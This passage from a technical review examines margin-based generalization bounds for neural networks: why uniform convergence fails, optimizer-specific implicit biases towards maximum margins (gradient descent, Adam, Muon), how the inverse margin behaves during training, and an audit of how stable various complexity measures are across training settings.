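The widths leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, obtain their rate by bounding how much the trained network depends on any one example. Li, Lei and colleagues, in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, remove the exponential dependence on depth by using the Rademacher complexity of only those networks close to the starting weights.

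The proof requires networks wider than anyone builds. Li and colleagues tested their rate on an artificial task with p input coordinates, where 1/γ₀ is at most proportional to p. Test error was about 0.15·p²/n, in line with the formula, even though the networks had only 128 hidden units. The required width includes a factor of 1/γ₀^8, which is already 1.7 million when p = 6 and 1/γ₀ = 6. The agreement suggests that the rate also holds for networks much narrower than the proof requires.

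The margin γ₀ depends on the data and the starting weights, so it is fixed before training begins. These theorems therefore do not imply that a trained network with a larger output margin has a lower error.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Almost all bounds that apply to unmodified networks are far above 100%. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found a problem that better constants cannot fix. They trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST training sets of different sizes, using SGD with a batch size of 1. They stopped training when 99% of the examples had margins of at least 10, then computed the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues with a margin threshold of 10.

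Test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew as n^0.68. The table uses the fitted rates for this and other settings to show the effect of ten times as much data.

| Setting | Bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size 1 | × 4.8 | × 0.37 |
| Batch size 1, median margin as threshold | × 3.0 | × 0.37 |
| Batch size 32 | × 0.59 | × 0.36 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | × 0.86 | × 0.45 |

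The growth came from the weights. With batch size 1, the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The median margin grew only as n^0.2, too slowly to offset this growth. The norms also grew with n when training used squared error instead of cross-entropy, so the effect is not limited to losses that keep pushing the logits apart.

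Batch size 1 is an unusual choice. With batches of 32 the bounds did fall, but much more slowly than the error. At a fixed 16,384 examples, reducing the batch size lowered the test error slightly but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude. The bounds can therefore rank networks incorrectly even when n does not vary.

### A case where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all these bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training and true error for every classifier in a set at once, and it holds for all but a small fraction of possible training sets. The smallest useful set contains only the classifiers that the training algorithm produces. Nagarajan and Kolter construct a linear classification task on which even this set gives a bound too loose to be informative.

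Each input has a few signal coordinates, equal to 2yu, where y is the label and u is a vector of length 1/√n. The other D coordinates are Gaussian noise with a total length of about √32, or 5.7. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step, which adds up all the inputs multiplied by their labels. With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the scores work out as follows:

1. On a new example, the signal contributes 4 to the margin. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier almost never errs.
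2. On a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise, which adds about 32. The margin is about 36.
3. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example turns the 32 into −32. The margin becomes about −28, and the classifier gets every one of these altered examples wrong.

Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the altered set is as likely a training set as the original. Uniform convergence would require the classifier's error on such sets to be close to its true error, but its error on the altered set is 100% and its true error is almost zero. Excluding a small fraction of training sets does not help, because the same sets must be excluded for every classifier, and each classifier has its own bad set. The resulting bound is close to 100%.

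The linear margin bound fails on this task too. The weight vector is about 6√n long, which cancels the √n in the denominator, so the middle term is 2 × 6 × 5.7/36, or about 1.9, for any n. One weakness of the example is that the task changes with the size of the training set, because the signal u shrinks as n grows.

A second experiment uses a neural network and data without noise coordinates. The two classes lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units by SGD on n points, with n between 4,096 and 65,536. Test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The resulting set has the same distribution as the training set, but the network misclassified every point in it. The network's decision boundary was simple enough to classify new points well, but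 it bent around each training point.

The argument covers two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions. Existing techniques give bounds of this kind. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the argument also applies to PAC-Bayes bounds, which use noisy weights. It leaves open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

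### Limits on tight bounds

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) drop the restriction to uniform convergence in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. They consider any formula that estimates the true error from only the training set and the trained classifier, which they take to include margin bounds. If a class of classifiers has VC dimension d and the training set has at most d/2 examples, every such formula misses the true error by at least about 12.5 percentage points on at least 49% of the combinations of training algorithm and task that they consider. Large networks easily meet this condition because their VC dimension is typically at least the number of weights.

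The reason is that a training set this small leaves the labels of many inputs undetermined. Two tasks can agree on every training example and lead to the same trained network, which then does well on one task and badly on the other. A formula that uses only the network and the training set gives the same value for both tasks.

Knowing the training algorithm helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns a sufficiently rich set of tasks, no formula can accurately estimate its error on every task. For algorithms that can learn enough parity functions, which indicate whether a chosen subset of input bits contains an odd number of ones, no formula is accurate to within 25 percentage points. With eleven labels and a similar family of functions, the figure is 45 points.

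These results count every task equally, however rarely it occurs in practice, and tasks involving photographs are a tiny and unusual part of the total. A margin bound could be loose on most conceivable tasks and still be tight on those where trained networks reach large normalised margins. Gastpar and colleagues accept that other readings are possible and recommend bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and distribution. Their theorem does not conflict with the much tighter bound of Göring and colleagues, because that bound uses information beyond the training set and the trained network.

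### Can a loose bound still rank networks?

Defenders of margin bounds can reply that even a vacuous bound may rank networks correctly. Bartlett and colleagues similarly used their bound to compare distributions of margins across tasks rather than to certify an error rate.

The reply answers the complaint that the bounds exceed 100%, and it largely answers Gastpar and colleagues, whose theorems concern the numerical accuracy of bounds over all tasks. It does not answer Nagarajan and Kolter. The bounds they examined moved in the wrong direction when the training set grew or the batch size changed, and no constant factor can correct that. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the bounds rank ordinary networks correctly, using rank correlations from large collections of trained networks.

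None of the valid theorems among these bounds error by the unnormalised inverse margin, 1/γ², alone. The spectral and Frobenius bounds divide weight norms by the margin, Wei and Ma divide layer complexities by a different margin, and the gradient-descent rates depend on a margin fixed before training. Getting from the spectral bound to 1/γ² requires assuming that the compared networks have nearly equal spectral complexity. The experiments give little support for this assumption. In AlexNet the product of spectral norms kept growing during training, and in the MNIST networks it grew in proportion to the size of the training set while the stopping rule held the lowest margins near 10.

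## How the inverse margin falls and levels off during training

Most studies compute the inverse margin once, after training, but Zhang and Louis tracked it throughout. They trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a benchmark of small clothing images, using either SGD with momentum or Adam, with a learning rate of 0.01 and no early stopping. On their plot, which has a logarithmic epoch axis, the inverse margin dropped quickly with both optimizers and then levelled off, at a slightly higher value for Adam. Test error changed little.

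The curves for SGD and Adam had much the same shape and timing, although SGD first fitted all the training data at about epoch 27 and Adam at about epoch 114. This is possible because the robust margin γ is a 10th percentile, so it can be well above zero while a few hard examples are still misclassified.

### Why the fall is fast

γ crosses zero when training accuracy passes about 90%, and just after that 1/γ is at its largest. Raising γ from 0.1 to 1 cuts 1/γ from 10 to 1, but the same gain from 5 to 5.9 cuts it only from 0.20 to 0.17. Part of the quick drop and the later flatness therefore comes from taking a reciprocal.

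The cross-entropy loss also gives much more weight to examples with small margins. An example's effect on the weights is proportional to the steepness of the loss at its margin m, which with two classes is 1/(1 + exp(m)). This is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.5 at zero and 0.0067 at 5. One misclassified example with a margin of −2 counts as much as about 130 examples with margins of 5, so early training quickly raises the low margins that determine γ.

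### Why it slows down

At a large margin m, the pull is close to exp(−m). If a single example's margin grows at exactly that rate, exp(m) grows at a constant rate, and after a long time t the margin is close to the natural logarithm of t. The margin takes 255 units of time to grow from 5 to 6, and about 13,900 to grow from 9 to 10.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the same thing happens in linear classifiers with many examples. Their theorem applies to data that some linear classifier gets entirely right, a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, and a small fixed learning rate. From any starting point, the weights after t steps are

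w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the support vector machine's solution, scaled so that the smallest score margin is 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, so the weights grow without limit while their direction approaches the one with the largest margin. The loss has no term that favors this direction. The optimizer's tendency to reach it rather than other solutions that fit equally well is called an implicit bias. A similar theorem covers cross-entropy with more than two classes.

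The bias arises because examples with smaller margins contribute more to the gradient. Suppose ŵ gives two examples score margins of 1 and 1.5. After t steps their actual margins are roughly log t and 1.5·log t, so their contributions to the gradient are about 1/t and 1/t^1.5. At t = 10,000, the example with the smaller margin contributes about 100 times as much. In the long run, only the examples nearest the boundary still move the weights, so the weight vector becomes a weighted sum of those examples, as in a support vector machine.

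The direction of the weights improves slowly. The loss falls as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the gap between the current distance margin and the largest possible one shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) shows that progress is slow largely because the gradients shrink. Dividing each step by the size of the gradient improves the rate to log t/√t, which is 0.014 after a million steps, compared with 0.072 for 1/log t.

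### A floor or a slow decline?

If γ grows like log t, the inverse margin behaves roughly like 1/log t, which has no floor above zero.

| t | 1/log t | Change from previous row | 1/(log t)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.22 | −50% | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | −33% | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | −25% | 0.012 |

A decline proportional to 1/log t is hard to tell from a floor by eye. With t in epochs, 1/log t falls by 31% between epoch 114, when Adam first fitted all the data, and epoch 1,000. In the theorem, though, t is the number of steps, and with 400 steps per epoch the fall is only 17%. On a plot that also has to fit the steep initial drop, either decline could look flat. The "floor" that Zhang and Louis report is a fair description of their curves, but it isn't evidence that the margins stopped growing.

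Plotting the margin γ itself against log t would better distinguish logarithmic growth, which gives a rising straight line, from a true floor in the inverse margin, which gives a horizontal one. Zhang and Louis also recommend reporting the slope of a measure after interpolation, with both the measure and time on logarithmic scales. If the inverse margin falls as 1/log t, that slope is −0.22 at t = 100 and −0.11 at t = 10,000, so it would have to be measured quite precisely to distinguish it from zero.

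A much longer run by Soudry and colleagues suggests that the inverse margin falls slowly. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, using SGD with momentum, a constant learning rate and no regularisation.

| | Epoch 50 | Epoch 400 | Epoch 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
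| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

The norm, which they plot for the last layer, grew by about 7 between epochs 50 and 400 and by about 7 again between epochs 400 and 4,000, as expected under logarithmic growth. They did not report γ, but from the training loss and the formula for mean loss given earlier, it was at least 3.9 at epoch 400 and at least 8.1 at epoch 4,000. These are lower limits, so they don't prove that γ rose, but there is no sign of a floor in them.

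The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. As the weights grow, every margin grows in magnitude, including the negative margins of misclassified validation images, so the loss on those images rises roughly in proportion to log t. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise against using validation loss to decide when to stop training.

#### What would create a true floor

Weight decay can make the inverse margin level off, because it pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, and this pull does not fade as the margins grow. Take a single weight w, one example whose margin γ equals w, and the loss exp(−w) + λw²/2, where λ is the strength of the decay. The margin stops growing when exp(−w) = λw, which happens at 5.25 for λ = 0.001 and at 7.23 for λ = 0.0001. Weakening the decay tenfold therefore lowers the final inverse margin, 1/γ, only from 0.19 to 0.14.

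Soudry and colleagues note that with a fixed penalty of this kind, the final direction is generally not the maximum-margin one. Something similar holds for AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Xie and Li that the largest single weight in AdamW's solutions is bounded. In most networks this also caps the logits. In a network with batch normalisation, shrinking the weights that feed a normalisation layer does not shrink the logits, so to limit them the decay has to act on the last layer or on the normalisation layers' own scale parameters.

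Rounding can also set a floor on the inverse margin. In 32-bit floating point, 1 + exp(−m) rounds to exactly 1 once the margin m exceeds about 16.6, so the computed loss is zero. That margin corresponds to 1/γ = 0.06, which is below any value of 1/log t in the table. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found that such rounding errors can halt learning. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) points out that higher precision only postpones the problem, because cross-entropy keeps the logits growing.

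### The normalised margin

Dividing the margin by the weight scale shows whether a slow fall in 1/γ reflects better separation of the classes or only larger weights. Lyu and Li proved that in homogeneous networks the normalised margin tends to rise once the network fits its training data. They divide the smallest margin by ‖w‖^L, where L is the order of homogeneity, and they assume:

- The loss has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does.
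- At some point the total loss over the training set falls below log 2, which guarantees that every example is classified correctly.
- Training follows gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. Ordinary gradient descent also qualifies if its steps are small and the network is smooth, but this excludes ReLU networks.

The normalised margin can briefly decrease, so the theorem concerns a smoothed version. For the exponential loss, the smoothed margin is log(1/𝓛)/‖w‖^L, where 𝓛 is the total loss. It differs from the normalised margin by at most log n/‖w‖^L, which goes to zero as the weights grow.

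The proof splits each change in the weight vector into a part that lengthens it and a part that turns it. Homogeneity gives an exact formula for the lengthening, and hence a lower bound on how fast the norm grows at a given loss. Comparing this growth with the fall in the loss shows that the smoothed margin never falls, because lengthening alone cannot lower it and any turning raises it.

The weight norm grows as (log t)^(1/L). Raising it to the power L gives log t, so the output margins grow like log t at any depth, as in the linear case. But the normalised margin is bounded and converges to a limit. Late in training, nearly all the remaining growth in the output margins comes from the scale of the weights, which has no effect on predictions.

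The theorem has two limitations when applied to ordinary training. The limiting direction satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for the largest margin, a first-order test for an optimum. Passing this test guarantees the largest margin in linear classifiers but not in deep networks. The condition on the loss is also strict, since a total loss of log 2 over 50,000 training images is a mean loss of about 0.000014. The large comparisons of complexity measures stopped training at 0.01, and even the network that Soudry and colleagues trained for 4,000 epochs reached only 0.00003.

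Lyu and Li tested the prediction on convolutional networks trained on MNIST. At a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was still rising after 10,000 epochs, but had reached only about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012. The loss dropped below 10^(−800), too small for a 64-bit number to represent. Networks with bias terms, which are not homogeneous, behaved the same way. Longer training also moved the training and test images noticeably further from the decision boundary, so the larger normalised margin had some practical benefit.

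Later theorems relax the assumptions. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) covers steps computed from random batches and works with the margin directly instead of smoothing it. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to nearly homogeneous networks, including some with residual connections like those in ResNet-50. This extension requires a still lower training loss, and how much lower depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity. Gronich and Vardi show that other optimizers can favour margins measured in other norms.

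### When margins rise and test error worsens

Test error does not always fall as the normalised margin rises. Breiman's arc-gv experiment showed this for boosting, and Zhu, Huang and Yao later found the same for neural networks in *On Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (2018).

In one experiment, networks with five convolutional layers were trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels randomly permuted, and each margin was divided by an estimate of the product of the spectral norms. A narrow network, with 50 channels per layer and 92,610 weights, began to overfit after about 10 epochs, when its test error rose while its training error kept falling. Its large margins began to shrink at around the same epoch, although its small margins grew throughout. The network could fit the wrong labels only by reducing its margins on easy examples, so the shrinking of the large margins was a usable signal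 to stop training.

A network with 400 channels and 5.8 million weights overfitted in a similar way, but with no sign of it in the training margins. The network had enough capacity to raise its small and large margins together, so the whole distribution kept improving while test error got worse.

The number of weights alone does not determine which pattern appears. The table covers the other combinations that Zhu and colleagues describe.

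| Network | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 400-channel network | large margins eventually shrink | not reported |
| AlexNet | large margins eventually shrink | large margins eventually shrink |
| VGG-16 | all margins keep growing | large margins eventually shrink |
| ResNet-18 | all margins keep growing | large margins eventually shrink |

CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10, and Mini-ImageNet is harder still. The 400-channel network could raise all its margins on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, and ResNet-18 could do so on CIFAR-100 but not on Mini-ImageNet. Margins stop tracking test error when a network is large relative to the difficulty of its data, as is usual in modern practice. A tighter estimate of the spectral norms let the margins track test error in somewhat larger networks, but this too failed as the networks grew further.

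The successes also depended on using high percentiles of the normalised margins, the 60th or 80th in Zhu and colleagues' tests of the narrow network. Low percentiles followed training error instead. With a tenth of the labels permuted, γ probably lies among the mislabelled examples, whose margins rose throughout. The inverse of γ would then have kept falling as the narrow network overfitted, even though the network's large margins signalled the overfitting.

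Zhu and colleagues chose some of their thresholds by checking which ones best matched test error, so the measure's successes partly reflect that choice. Its failures are not clear-cut either, because in one run of the 400-channel network the inverse of the 95th-percentile margin matched both low points of the test error. A suitable percentile may exist for many networks, but someone without test data would not know which one to use.

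Theoretical results for linear classifiers, where the maximum-margin limit is exact, also show that training on towards a larger margin can make a classifier worse. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study settings with more weights than examples, where the labels follow a logistic model and so some are noisy. Gradient descent with early stopping needs polynomially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error rate, whereas any classifier that fits all the training labels, including the maximum-margin one, can need exponentially many.

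Late training can also improve generalisation. In Soudry and colleagues' run, validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9% between epochs 400 and 4,000. The improvement is much larger in "grokking", where a network fits its training data and only much later begins to classify new examples well. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* reports grokking without regularisation when the loss is changed to avoid rounding errors.

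Once the network fits its training data, the inverse margin cannot be used to tell whether test error is rising, falling or constant. In all three cases, 1/γ falls slowly as the logits grow, or stays level because of weight decay. During the initial drop, the inverse margin does move with test error, but so does training error, which is easier to compute. In Zhang and Louis's runs, test error was nearly flat while the inverse margin was flat, so there was no late change in test error that the measure could have missed.

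## How stable margins are across optimizers

Many settings of the weights fit the same training data, and the optimizer affects which one training reaches. If the inverse margin tracks generalisation, it should hardly change when switching optimizers leaves test error the same. In theory, normalised margins may not behave this way, because each optimizer tends to enlarge the margin relative to its own measure of weight size.

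### Each optimizer has its own norm

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given Euclidean length. Measuring step size differently gives a different optimizer. If the size of a step is the largest change in any single weight, the best step moves every weight by the same amount, against the sign of its gradient. This is sign gradient descent, and Signum is the version with momentum. Adam behaves similarly when the gradient changes slowly, because the ratio that sets its step for each weight is then close to +1 or −1.

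Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It averages the gradients with momentum and factors the result as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions and Σ holds the gradient's strength along each. It then steps along UVᵀ, which sets all these strengths to 1. If the averaged gradient has a strength of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, gradient descent moves 100 times as far along the first, while Muon moves equally far along both. Muon's step is the steepest possible under a limit on the step's spectral norm.

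The choice of norm matters even with two weights and one training example. Suppose the input is (3, 1), its label is +1, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent adds only multiples of the input, so its weights point along (3, 1). Sign descent moves both weights equally, so its weights point along (1, 1).

| Weights | Score | Score ÷ Euclidean norm | Score ÷ largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
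| (3, 1), from gradient descent | 10 | 3.16 | 3.33 |
| (1, 1), from sign descent | 4 | 2.83 | 4.00 |

Gradient descent has the larger margin by the first normaliser and sign descent by the second.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that steepest descent in linear classifiers favours the margin in its own norm. Gronich and Vardi extend this to Adam, Muon and other optimizers with momentum, and to homogeneous networks of any order L. Their theorem makes these main assumptions:

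- The task has two classes, the loss has an exponential tail, and the training steps are infinitely small.
- The network's output varies smoothly with its weights. This excludes ReLU but allows its square.
- The learning rate shrinks faster than t^(1/L − 1), but slowly enough that its sum over time is infinite. With L = 2, it must shrink faster than 1/√t, so 1/t qualifies.
- The direction of the weights converges, and the margin in the limit is positive.
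- For Adam, the constant ε in the denominator is zero and the learning rate never rises.

The limiting direction then satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin, as in Lyu and Li's theorem for gradient descent, but the norm that defines the margin depends on the optimizer. It is the Euclidean norm for gradient descent with momentum, the largest absolute weight for Adam and Signum, and the largest spectral norm of any layer for Muon. In practice, people often use Muon for the weight matrices and Adam for the remaining parameters. The norm for this combination is either the largest absolute value among Adam's parameters or Muon's norm times the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's, whichever is larger. The ratio of the learning rates therefore also affects which margin grows.

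The proof shows that the effect of momentum vanishes as the learning rate shrinks. Momentum averages gradients over a fixed stretch of training. With a smaller learning rate, the weights move less during that stretch, so the average approaches the current gradient in every coordinate where the gradient is relatively large. In those coordinates, Adam's ratio approaches ±1, so Adam behaves like sign descent. The other coordinates contribute too little to affect the limit.

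The result for Adam is sensitive to its conditions. Once the gradients shrink far below ε late in training, Adam's denominator is almost constant, so Adam behaves like gradient descent. Wang and colleagues (2021) kept ε in their analysis and found a bias towards the Euclidean margin instead. Gronich and Vardi drop ε because it is usually negligible at the gradient sizes of ordinary training. Their third condition rules out a constant learning rate, and *Watch Your Step* (2026), a follow-up, argues that Adam's bias depends on the learning-rate schedule. It also cites work showing that training on batches in a fixed order can give Adam a different bias from training on all the data at once.

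Gronich and Vardi tested the theorem by training networks with one hidden layer to tell even from odd digits in 2,048 MNIST images. They used a learning rate proportional to t^(−0.8) and stopped at a loss of 10^(−8). Gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin and Muon the largest spectral margin. Signum reached the largest margin relative to the largest weight, ahead of Adam, as expected if Adam only approximates sign descent. The pattern also held for ordinary ReLU, which the theorem does not cover, and in a four-layer network that separated cats from aeroplanes. The direction of the weights settled early, and its cosine similarity to the final direction stayed above 0.99 throughout the second half of training.

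Whether Adam or gradient descent gives a larger normalised margin depends on the normaliser. Muon's norm is closer than Adam's or gradient descent's to the one in the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues, because a product of L spectral norms is at most the largest of them to the power L. Gronich and Vardi leave open whether the margin an optimizer is biased towards helps it generalise.

### Raw margins at the same loss

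The inverse margin, 1/γ, contains none of these norms. At a given training loss, the raw margins of different optimizers can differ only by a limited amount. If the losses on 2,048 examples add up to 10^(−8), the smallest output margin must lie between 18.4 and 26.0, so it differs between optimizers by a factor of at most 1.4. Any larger difference in a normalised margin comes from the norm of the weights.

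Some difference in margin between optimizers remains even at equal loss. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple case in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. The classes form m blocks of n related classes, such as breeds of dog. Each class has one input, which combines a part of strength a shared across the block with a part of strength b ≥ a unique to the class. A linear classifier starts from zero and trains without momentum, which reduces Adam to sign descent. For large m and n, Muon has a larger average output margin than Adam at any given loss. Its margin is also larger than gradient descent's at equal loss, except when the loss is extremely low.

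The difference comes from how strongly each optimizer separates blocks relative to classes within a block, which is measured by a ratio ρ. This ratio is √(a²n + b²)/b for Muon and 1 + an/b for Adam. With a = b and 100 blocks of 100 classes, ρ is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. If a class's logit leads the others in its own block by u, it leads those in other blocks by u·(1 + (ρ − 1)/n), which is 1.09u for Muon and 2u for Adam. The margin is u, the smaller of the two leads.

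Solving the loss formula for u at a loss of 0.01 gives a margin of 12.7 for Muon and 9.2 for Adam. Adam's margin is smaller because it pushes the other blocks so far away that nearly all its remaining loss comes from the 99 classes in the same block, and a smaller lead over those classes is enough to reach the same loss. Every class has the same margin in this symmetric task, so γ equals the average margin. 1/γ is therefore 0.079 for Muon and 0.109 for Adam, which makes Adam's inverse margin 1.4 times Muon's at the same training loss.

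Ruan and colleagues also measured margins in a vision transformer, ViT-S, trained on ImageNet. They fitted a linear classifier to the output of each layer and averaged its margins over corrupted test images. At the last layer, the average was 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. The network trained with Muon was also the most accurate on corrupted images. The networks were trained with equal budgets rather than to equal losses, and these averages over test images are not the robust margin of a training set. Still, the largest average is only 1.2 times the smallest.

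### Measuring stability

The broadest evidence on the inverse margin itself comes from an audit by Zhang and Louis. They trained three architectures (Network-in-Network, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which gives six groups. Within each group they varied:

- the optimizer, either Adam or SGD with momentum
- the learning rate, with seven values from 0.001 to 0.1
- the stopping rule, either the first epoch with 100% training accuracy or the first with a training loss below 0.01

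They repeated every combination with eight random seeds, so a full group contains 28 settings and 224 runs. Muon was not among the optimizers.

Their first score, conditional measure spread (CMS), compares runs with nearly the same test error. For a measure C and a tolerance δ, it takes every pair of runs r and s in a group whose test errors differ by at most δ:

CMS = median of |ln C_r − ln C_s| over these pairs

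Raising e to the power of the CMS gives the factor by which the measure typically differs between two such runs. The second score, excess CMS (eCMS), separates the effect of training settings from that of chance. It is the median for pairs with different settings minus the median for pairs that differ only in their seed, or zero if that difference is negative. The final value of each score is its median over the six groups.

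Consider four invented runs at a tolerance of 1 percentage point.

| Run | Optimizer | Seed | Test error | 1/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adam | 1 | 8.0% | 0.20 |
| B | Adam | 2 | 8.4% | 0.21 |
| C | SGD | 1 | 8.6% | 0.16 |
| D | SGD | 2 | 9.8% | 0.10 |

The comparison excludes run D because its error differs from that of every other run by more than a point. The logarithmic differences are 0.05 between A and B, 0.22 between A and C, and 0.27 between B and C. The CMS is their median, 0.22, which corresponds to a factor of 1.25. The two pairs with different optimizers have a median difference of 0.25. Subtracting the 0.05 between A and B, which differ only in their seed, gives an eCMS of 0.20.

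In the real data, the inverse margin had a CMS of 0.207 and an eCMS of 0.194 at the same tolerance. It typically differed by a factor of 1.23 between two runs with matching test error, and the training settings caused much more of this spread than the seeds did. The inverse margin was the fifth most stable of the 24 measures in the audit. The table compares it with some of the others.

| Measure | CMS at 1% | Typical factor | Range over groups | CMS at 5% |
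|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes | 0.08 | 1.09 | 0.03–0.11 | 0.10 |
| Inverse margin | 0.21 | 1.23 | 0.11–0.24 | 0.25 |
| Sum of spectral norms | 0.86 | 2.4 | 0.52–1.33 | 1.12 |
| Path norm over margin | 0.95 | 2.6 | 0.19–1.56 | 1.29 |
| Path norm | 1.07 | 2.9 | 0.25–1.56 | 1.37 |
| Product of spectral norms over margin | 65.3 | about 10^28 | 3.6–190 | 73.6 |
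| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | about 10^28 | 3.6–190 | 73.7 |

At a tolerance of 5 points, the inverse margin had a CMS of 0.246 and an eCMS of 0.210. Its CMS ranged from 0.145 for Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10, where it was steadiest, to 0.364 for ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, where it was least steady. Even the highest CMS corresponds to a factor of only 1.44.

Dividing a norm by the margin barely improves its stability across optimizers. For example, the product of spectral norms is as unstable when divided by the margin, which gives the inverse of a normalised margin, as it is alone. The raw margin is far more stable. These results fit the theory of optimizer-specific norms. Raw margins cannot differ much at a similar training loss, so the optimizer mostly affects the weights.

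CMS is a median, so half of the pairs differ by more than the typical factor, and some path norms differ by far more. In one comparison on MNIST, a ResNet-50 trained with SGD had a path norm of 2,980 and a test error of 2.2%, while one trained with Adam had a path norm of 0.173 and a test error of 1.6%. The path norms differed by a factor of about 17,000 and the test errors by 0.6 percentage points. Zhang and Louis publish no comparable list of extreme cases for the inverse margin.

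### What the scores can be compared with

CMS does not change when a measure is multiplied by a constant, but it doubles when the measure is squared. The audit uses 1/γ. With 1/γ², the score would be 0.41, and the inverse margin would drop from fifth place to sixth.

Powers have a much larger effect on products over layers. Within a group, where depth is constant, the sum and the product of spectral norms rank networks identically. Yet the sum scores 0.86 and the product 65.5, because the sum uses a root of the product. The figure of 10^28 therefore mostly reflects the number of layers in the product. It is fairer to compare the inverse margin, at 0.21, with the sum, at 0.86, and the inverse margin is still clearly steadier.

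Stability is also not enough to make a measure useful. The parameter count has a perfect stability score because every run in a group has the same architecture, so it cannot be used to distinguish between them. Zhang and Louis acknowledge this and treat stability as necessary but not sufficient.

A useful measure has to differ more between networks with different errors than between networks with the same error. As a rough check, we can compare pairs of networks whose test errors differ by up to 1 point with pairs whose errors differ by up to 5. The typical difference in the inverse margin rises only from a factor of 1.23 to 1.28. This comparison understates any real relationship, because the second group includes all the pairs in the first. Still, it gives no sign that the inverse margin changes much when test error changes by a few points.

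### Whether the stopping rules steady the margin

Both stopping rules end training when the network fits the training data to a certain degree, which may itself hold γ steady. Zhang and Louis do not report testing this, but the loss formula makes it plausible. When the loss is small, dividing it by three raises the margin by only about 1.1, for example from 6 to 7.1. That is a factor of 1.18, close to the typical difference of 1.23 in the audit, so two runs could differ threefold in training loss and still count as stable by this score.

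The audit may therefore have compared margins under the conditions that favour them most. These conditions did not favour weight norms, because a network can reach a loss of 0.01 with large or small weights. Recomputing CMS for runs with matching test errors but deliberately different training losses would show how much of the stability comes from the stopping rules.

The evidence is less favourable when training-set size varies. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 with Adam on growing subsets of CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 0.001, the inverse margin fell smoothly, roughly as a power of training-set size. At 0.01, the fall stalled partway and then resumed, although the accuracy curve had no such kink.

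Changing the optimizer had a similar effect on a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST at a learning rate of 0.01. The inverse margin fell steadily with SGD and momentum, but with Adam it developed a bump after about 1,000 examples, although the two networks generalised about equally well. The 2020 form of the measure falls as 1/√n when γ is constant, so a stall means γ was shrinking about as fast as 1/√n, and a bump means it was shrinking faster.

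Anyone using the inverse margin to judge how more data helps a network could mistake such a bump for worse generalisation. CMS would not reveal the problem, because the audit's listed settings do not include training-set size. The bump also occurred in an architecture outside the six groups.

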